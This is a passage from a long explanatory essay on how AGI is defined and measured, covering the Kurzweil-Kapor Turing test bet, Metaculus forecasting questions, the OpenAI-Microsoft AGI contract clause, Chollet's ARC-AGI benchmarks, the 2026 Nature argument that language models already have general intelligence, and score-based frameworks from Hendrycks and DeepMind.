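Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 3, for a median of 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer does better than two of them and meets the second condition. This condition guards against gullible judges, because even a judge who believes that everyone is human has to rank somebody last.

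The ranking is stricter than it looks, because even a real person who secretly took the computer's place would fail many trials. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, that person would finish in the top two only about half the time, or somewhat more often counting ties.

The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet call for at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If its chance of passing each trial is 60%, it has a 22% chance of passing all three, a 65% chance of passing at least two, and a 94% chance of passing at least one. A committee will have to settle such details. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and those two choose a third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone with a "middle ground" position.

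The definition of a human may cause trouble too. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, and under the rules, using an external computer may count as enhancement. Kapor and Kurzweil presumably wanted to stop a foil from becoming part machine. By 2029, though, a strict reading could exclude anyone who regularly uses an AI assistant. The two men can change a rule that is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. They could therefore fix this one, but any change would give the loser grounds for complaint.

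The agreement has already been useful once, in June 2014, when the organisers of a London event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from accepting the result, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Goostman had not taken the test that he and Kapor agreed on, so he had a reason to reject the result that did not depend on his opinion of the program.

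The bet is still open. The longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments lasted 15 minutes, while the bet allows two hours for each candidate. In a September 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time. The median forecast on a separate question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, was April 2029, which makes a pass before 2030 only somewhat more likely than not. Fewer people had answered that question, but the gap suggests that forecasters pay close attention to how a test is set up.

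The result will settle who gets the $20,000. Under the rules, a computer that the judges cannot reliably tell from a human also counts as having shown human-level intelligence, but only Kapor and Kurzweil have agreed to that. Someone who shares Block's doubts about behavioural tests could accept that Kurzweil had won and still deny that the machine was intelligent. A win for Kapor could be equally hard to interpret. Companies train their assistants to admit to being AI, so a very capable system might lose only because nobody had prepared it to pose as a person.

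### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, which combines many forecasters' predictions into a single estimate, asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and when someone will announce the first "general" one. The weaker question dates from January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, leaves out the word "weakly" and lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market's copy of the stronger question, gives conditions that at least some people could meet.

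| Question | Condition | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest no longer runs, so someone has to choose an equivalent |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns | Specialised models had done this by 2019 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Models have reached the score; outsiders can rarely check the training limit |
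| Weakly general | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Still possible to run, but harder to interpret |
| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Still possible to run; somebody has to organise it |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Probably the hardest of the eight |
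| General | Average at least 90% on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Models have done this |
| General | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, APPS, at the first attempt | Still possible to run, though developers now mostly report newer benchmarks |

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The system has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase, so grammar alone doesn't give the answer. Kocijan and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that language models with extra training on such sentences had passed 90% accuracy by 2019, but doubted that the models had acquired much common sense.

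The condition based on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, no longer works well. OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, well above the 600 that put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016. But the condition also limits how many SAT papers the system may have trained on, because its author wanted to test mathematical ability, not familiarity with the exam. Current models train on huge collections of text that may well contain dozens of old papers, and developers rarely publish the full contents. To meet the condition as written, a developer would have to show that it had filtered out all but a few of those papers.

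The video game has a similar problem. Players must find keys and avoid traps for a long time before they score any points, which made the game very difficult for programs that learned by trial and error. The 100-hour limit was meant to measure how quickly a system learns. But a language model may have already read several guides to the game, so it could get through all 24 rooms by following directions, without learning much from playing.

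Metaculus also requires a single "unified" system, so a team can't meet the conditions with four separate narrow programs. The system has to be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress during a game. But if a language model passes the Ferrari kit to a separate program that controls robot arms, people could disagree about whether that is one system using a tool or two systems joined together.

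Even the conditions seem to have changed. In the Manifold copy, a general system has to score at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects and at least 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the wording from March 2026, has only the average. There was a good case for dropping the minimum for each subject. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled, so a system that knew virology perfectly could have scored below 75% because the answer key was wrong. But the change means that people who made forecasts in 2021 may have been predicting a slightly different event.

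Somebody can settle the stronger question by demonstrating a system that meets every condition. A "confident credible statement" from its developers also counts, as does a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. The weaker question has similar rules, but a vote is held only if there is a dispute. Murray's announcements were confident, so whether they would qualify depends on whether they were credible. The date of arrival is the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, not the day of the ruling. A committee that meets in 2028 could therefore decide that weakly general AI arrived in 2026.

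The latest forecasts on Metaculus are 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. About 1,800 people have forecast the first date and 1,900 the second. Both estimates are very uncertain. The first ranges from September 2026 to November 2029, and the second from March 2028 to October 2036.

The forecasts for the stronger question have moved steadily earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026 and then to 2030. Forecasts for the weaker question have moved later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported that forecasters in 2023 expected a weakly general system by 2026. The forecast was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 23 June 2028 by June 2026, although AI systems improved a great deal between those two forecasts. Forecasters may partly be predicting when someone will revive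 a defunct contest and test a system on an old video game, which makes the date a poor guide to what machines can do.

Metaculus had no such difficulty with a narrower question, whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The answer was no, and anyone could check that without deciding what AGI is.

### OpenAI and Microsoft's clause

Far more money depended on the same question in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI built such a system, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The wording became public through exhibits in a court case between Elon Musk and Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

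The definition is clear enough to explain what a company hopes to build, but much less clear as a condition in a contract. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with equal numbers of workers, and a system outperforms people in six of them. If those six are badly paid and account for only 35% of all wages, the system outperforms people in most occupations but not in most work measured by value. The definition also leaves open how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need, and whether physical work such as nursing and plumbing counts.

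OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to replace their earlier criterion for AGI with a financial one. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the successive versions of the clause. He quotes a report by The Information about a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

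A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but the condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that chooses advertisements, while a generally intelligent machine might earn nothing if its makers gave it away.

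In October 2025 the companies changed the process so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts or the evidence they would consider. The panel would also have had nothing to verify unless OpenAI made a declaration.

Once the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would have stopped and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. An independent panel was a sensible response to this conflict, but its members would still have needed to interpret the definition.

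In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They did not repeat the definition. If OpenAI had made Altman's remark to *Forbes* that winter a formal declaration of AGI, the panel would have had to examine it.

The clause lasted two more months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments no longer depend on technological progress. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirmed that the companies had scrapped the clause.

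| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | None needed |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |
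| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI.

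The clause therefore never settled whether any system was AGI. Two large companies with good lawyers had seven years to make the criterion workable, and they replaced it with dates. This is some evidence that the short definition was unsuitable for a high-stakes decision. It is weaker evidence that no definition could work, because the companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, such as Amazon.

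OpenAI has been even less definite about its next target. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they said they would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. A criterion written after the system exists can be made to fit whatever the company has built.

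### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence first and then designed a test for it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks. By this definition, someone who becomes good at a new game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than someone who needs a year to reach the same standard, if both started with the same relevant knowledge.

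Chollet expressed this as a formula. Leaving out several weights, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems, each with priors of 2 units, reach the same skill on tasks of equal difficulty. If the first needs 2 units of experience and the second needs 18, their totals are 4 and 20, so the first scores five times as high.

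Chollet's definition closely resembles those of Voss and Wang, who also treated learning as central. Deep Blue would score very low on his formula because its priors were enormous. But like the weights in AIXI, the quantities in the formula depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and Chollet needed a practical substitute.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

His substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines, and the second grids are the same except that yellow fills every space the outlines completely enclose.

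Chollet tried to hold the priors constant. The puzzles require only simple ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry, and inside and outside. They don't require language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some are secret, so developers can't prepare answers to them.

Language models did poorly on the first version for years, but about half its puzzles were evidently open to brute-force search, which is not what Chollet wanted to measure. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved 20% of the secret puzzles, mainly by searching through large numbers of combinations of simple operations, and all the entries together solved 49%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, has since verified a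 score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but makes brute-force search less useful. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on the context. In one kind of puzzle, a small key shows which colour to give to shapes with one, two or three holes, and the system has to work out what the key is for. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models at first scored in the low single digits. Prothean claimed to have solved this benchmark in under a second. It also didn't stay difficult for long, and forecasters on Metaculus expect the best score before 2027 to be about 96.5%.

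ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with small games. The system sees a grid and can take actions, but nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. It has to try things, notice what changes, work out the goal and carry what it has learned into harder levels. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything scores badly. This is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions because the test records learning as it happens. People could solve all the games. The best AI score in the foundation's launch paper was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

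To judge whether replacing a test each time machines master it moves the goalposts, it helps, as with chess, to look at what people wanted the test to measure beforehand. Chollet has kept the definition of intelligence he published in 2019, and the success of brute-force search on his first puzzles was a specific reason to think they measured it badly. In his view, the replacements can stop, and AGI will have arrived, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable standard, but no single test can show that a system has met it, because someone may later devise such a task.

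### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, went unbeaten for about six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the game, manages its memory and passes on its actions. The foundation treats results from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, as the fair basis for comparison. Its Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context, the information available to a model at any moment.

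After several hundred moves in a long game, the record of what happened may be too long for the model to use well, so parts of it have to be shortened or discarded. If a discovery from the first level is lost, the model wastes actions making it again. A model with a well-managed record therefore has an advantage, much like a person who takes the test with a well-organised notebook rather than a pile of loose pages.

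The second score does not reflect a later improvement by OpenAI, as The Next Web stressed in its report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI nevertheless announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further progress. That is true of the 99.9% score, but with the Standard harness Astra was still 37.3 points short of the maximum, which leaves plenty of room to compare it with later models.

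The more relevant score depends on the claim. The 62.7% is better for judging whether Astra is a better model than Opus 5, because a special harness could account for much of any difference. But a claim about general intelligence concerns a whole system, and there is no obvious reason to exclude its memory. The 99.9% would be strong evidence for such a claim if the same features helped Astra with unfamiliar work of every kind. It would be weaker if engineers had adjusted those features for games like these, because some of the skill would then be the engineers' own.

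The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which fits Chollet's view that any one version of the benchmark tests only part of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can hold a conversation, manage a project for a month or assemble a model Ferrari.

A score of 99.9% also does not measure the quantity in Chollet's formula. The benchmark counts the actions a system takes during the games, but not the experience it had before them. A developer could invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing any of the secret ones. The model would then learn each new game in very few moves, as would a person who had spent years playing such games. Under Chollet's definition, that practice should lower the model's intelligence score. To account for it, outsiders would need to know what the model had trained on, which is the same information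 they lack for Metaculus's SAT condition.

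## Do present systems have general intelligence?

In February 2026 four academics wrote in *Nature* that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". The wording is close to Murray's, but *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) supports it with an argument whose premises readers can check one by one. Four months earlier, 33 other researchers had scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI. The two groups disagreed more about what general intelligence requires than about what language models could do.

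### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. They started from a common informal definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, they looked for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each field. Their argument goes roughly like this:

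1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like a human one.
3. Behaviour that is good enough evidence of general intelligence in a person should be good enough in a machine.
4. Current language models behave in this way.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three levels. They don't think any single test can settle the question, and they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

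| Level | What a system has to show | Their verdict on the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people make any |

People usually credit a stranger with general intelligence on evidence from the first level alone. Chen and colleagues therefore think there is already more evidence of general intelligence in the models than anyone would require for a person.

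The order of the levels makes sense for people. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly follow a film and remember yesterday's conversation, so nobody bothers to check. A language model that succeeds at the expert level may lack some of the ordinary abilities that people assume an expert has, so those abilities have to be tested separately.

### Do people have general intelligence?

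Some philosophers and psychologists deny that anyone has general intelligence. The four academics call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They assume that people do have general intelligence, and say Turing would probably have agreed. Kenny Easwaran doubted this in a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Turing had a precise concept of a universal *computer*, which can do anything another computer of its kind can do, given a description of that machine. Easwaran saw no sign that Turing thought of intelligence as universal in the same way. Turing's 1950 paper has "intelligence" in its title but uses the word only once afterwards.

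The argument can hold without Turing's support, and even without its first premise. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". This comparison could be true even if nobody has general intelligence, but it would then mean only that the models match people, and someone would still have to say in which abilities.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, makes this difficulty its main objection. Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and which makes them think of C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Magnus is wrong that people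 adopted the term recently, but right about how many readers now understand it. Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, and a reader who misses this will think they claimed far more than they did.

### What can a general intelligence do without?

To show that a quality isn't necessary for intelligence, the four academics usually describe someone who lacks it and still seems intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't need a body that can act. People would also call an alien intelligent if they knew it only from its radio messages.

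Two philosophers on Daily Nous were not persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it an "anthropocentric bias" to count human tasks that involve movement. A motionless alien might be highly intelligent without meeting that definition. The academics could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task. Will Conner's objection is harder to answer. He thought people consider a body necessary because a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did throughout his life. But an AI agent also gets feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code, so this requirement may not exclude machines without bodies.

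Conner also suggested that a general intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and pursue those goals flexibly. The article concedes that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user starts a task. It replies that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner found this reply hasty, because he thought a system might have intelligence without general intelligence, and that the article's examples establish only intelligence.

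The oracle is a good example of intelligence without initiative. But an oracle that only answers questions never has to notice that a plan is failing or that nobody has asked the most important question. Coding agents show some initiative, because they set themselves smaller goals to reach the one they are given. An employee who does every task excellently but never looks for another is still intelligent, so it seems too strict to require that a system's largest goals be its own. The ability to form useful smaller goals is a more reasonable requirement, and people can test for it.

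A more serious objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. The article replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took one year. This is true of skill at chess, but Chollet and Wang both treat learning as more important to intelligence than skill. The reply therefore works only for people who already define intelligence by what a system can do now.

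The slow chess master also keeps what they have learned and can take up another game next year. A language model's network usually stops changing before the model is released. David Duffy defended the models on Daily Nous by comparing them to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that can leave someone unable to recall previous conversations. He didn't think such a deficit meant a person lacked general intelligence. This is probably the best defence of premise 2, because most people would agree with him about the patient, who can still reason, talk and use a lifetime's knowledge. But the patient may be unable to learn a new job, and Voss defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, so by his definition that would be a loss of general intelligence.

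The article treats factual errors in the same way, noting that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objected that models make completely different kinds of mistakes than people do. Another commenter thought that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers were likely to be weak, but that nobody could predict this for a language model. An examiner could test this second claim by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer, then comparing their confidence with the number they got right.

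### Is the same behaviour the same evidence?

The third premise prompted the most fundamental disagreement. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge whether other people understand something from their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, so it would be unfair to demand more from a machine.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that people also rely on background knowledge when they judge another person's intelligence. They know that the person has a human brain, grew up and went to school. He compared this to judging whether the fruit in a shop grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people make imitation fruit. Developers train language models on human writing to produce similar writing, so fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

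Maudlin's comparison is less convincing for expert-level evidence. A proof that imitates other proofs is still a real proof if it has no errors, whereas imitation fruit isn't fruit. And just as the shopper can cut the fruit open, an examiner can give a model problems increasingly unlike any it has encountered and see whether its answers get worse.

When someone asked whether good enough performance could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no, because Block's lookup table would produce the same output without intelligence. His disagreement with the article is therefore partly about what intelligence is, and more impressive results from the models could not resolve it.

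Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objected that language models, unlike the human mind, are not black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens (short pieces of text). In his view, this mechanism explains what the models do without reference to intelligence. He would require evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

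This standard seems impossible for a computer program to meet, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, the standard would also imply that humans had never been intelligent, a conclusion nobody would accept. And the known mechanism explains less than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that a model predicts the next token is not enough to explain how it chooses the right one in a difficult proof. Bergen told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded.

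Ali Hasan raised a related objection about understanding. Critics say that language models have no internal model of the physical world, and the article answers that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Hasan noted that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, which the article doesn't address. Searle imagined someone who gives good answers in Chinese by following written rules for combining characters, without understanding a word. By the article's standard, the room would have a model of the world if its rules covered enough questions.

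### Do the models supply the evidence?

Critics of premise 4 say that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and will fail at anything truly new. The olympiad results count against the strongest version of this criticism, because the organisers write new problems each year. But the models were trained on thousands of older problems that use similar techniques, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites Chollet's point that developers can produce skill with enough training data.

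*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system has met the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test all of them. This warning is fair, but nobody checks people for structural requirements before crediting them with intelligence, so anyone who demands this of a machine has to explain why each requirement is necessary.

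Conner's requirement of transfer is easier to investigate. An examiner could invent a scoring system, teach it to a model as part of a card game, and then see whether the model recognises the same system in a set of tax rules. People often fail at this too, so the examiner would need to test people on the same problem. The olympiad medals aren't evidence of transfer, because they show what a model can do in a field it has been extensively prepared for.

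### A score out of 100

A more systematic way to check premise 4 is to list human abilities and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test.

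That theory, named Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, groups human abilities according to a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains from it and made each count for 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
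| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
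| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 got both points for deduction, two of the four for finding a hidden rule from examples, both for working out what other people know, and the single point for planning, but missed the single point for adapting to feedback, for a total of 7. The card-sorting task tests adapting to feedback, because the system has to infer an unstated rule from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-6 Astra's results on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which also come without instructions, suggest that newer models would do better here.

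The test describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions with an answer key, and people judge whether a system can do them using the best specific tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper. Small differences between scores therefore mean little.

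The zero scores for storing memories are the most important result in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues think other abilities hide this weakness. A model with a very large context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, can reread a whole project each time it needs a detail. Likewise, a model can search the web to make up for unreliable recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect relying on a large context window to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

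The models people use now have no official scores. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 57% is weak evidence of how Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year.

### Are these the right abilities, with the right weights?

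Equal weights are simple, but they can give strange results. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget every conversation. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had raised the problem themselves, and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but in an average, high scores can make up for a zero.

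Recalculating the published results with other weights shows how much depends on this choice.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| 40% for storing memories, with the rest shared equally | 18% | 38% |
| Equal weights, leaving out vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 0% | 0% |

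GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, and the paper's claim of rapid progress is secure. Its claim about how far GPT-5 was from AGI is much less secure, because the gap could be 37 percentage points, 62 or the full 100.

The choice of domains may also leave out abilities that machines lack. Psychologists found the domains by giving many tests to many people and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. This method shows how people differ, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly every adult has.

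The groups may not fit machines either. People who are good at mathematics usually have enough working memory to support it, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and less than half for working memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) combines eight of the ten domains into two broader components, leaving out vision and hearing. One is roughly acquired knowledge, including both kinds of long-term memory, and the other is the ability to handle new problems, including speed. GPT-5 scored 33 out of 50 (66%) for acquired knowledge and 14 out of 30 (47%) for new problems. It looks much more general on the first component than on the second, as Chollet would have expected. But the grouping counts the ability to store new memories as acquired knowledge, and leaving that domain out raises the first figure to 83%.

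According to the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory domains of the full theory out of their scale because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles. But they kept the hearing domain, which is worth 10%, so a deaf adult would lose points even though deafness has no bearing on general intelligence. A score of 100% also requires mastery of every domain, which is more than a university degree implies. Many people whom Chen and colleagues would use as examples of general intelligence would fall short of AGI on this scale.

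### From levels to profiles

An older proposal uses a scale instead of a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) built the scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* after comparing nine existing definitions. Most of these researchers, including Shane Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. They judged systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, and left out physical tasks. They also counted potential, so a system that could replace workers would qualify even if using it were illegal.

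| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems get separate ratings for narrow and general ability, so DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could be a "Virtuoso" narrow AI with no general ability. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", because they wrote short essays competently but were still weak at most tasks, including mathematics. The researchers thought that a "Competent AGI" would best match most earlier definitions of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that systems from about 2024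 were still only Emerging on this scale.

The scale explains how two people can agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, if one means Emerging AGI (level 1) and the other means Competent AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that AGI was already here because of the models' breadth. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial, but replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics must also be reliably correct. They placed the earlier claim at level 1.

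The comparison with *skilled* adults is so demanding that a typical person might not qualify as a Competent general intelligence. Suppose an office worker has learned four of ten tasks, which include translation, programming and tax law, and does two of those four better than half the people who have the skill. The worker reaches the 50th percentile on only two of the ten tasks, well short of "most". Chen and colleagues reach a more generous verdict largely because they compare models with individual people.

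Morris and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could use the scale to classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scale for treating every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five grades of generality based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

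DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the levels with a profile across ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Legg was again one of the researchers.

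They propose measuring each faculty in three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks that it hasn't seen before, and have an independent group check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms in each faculty.

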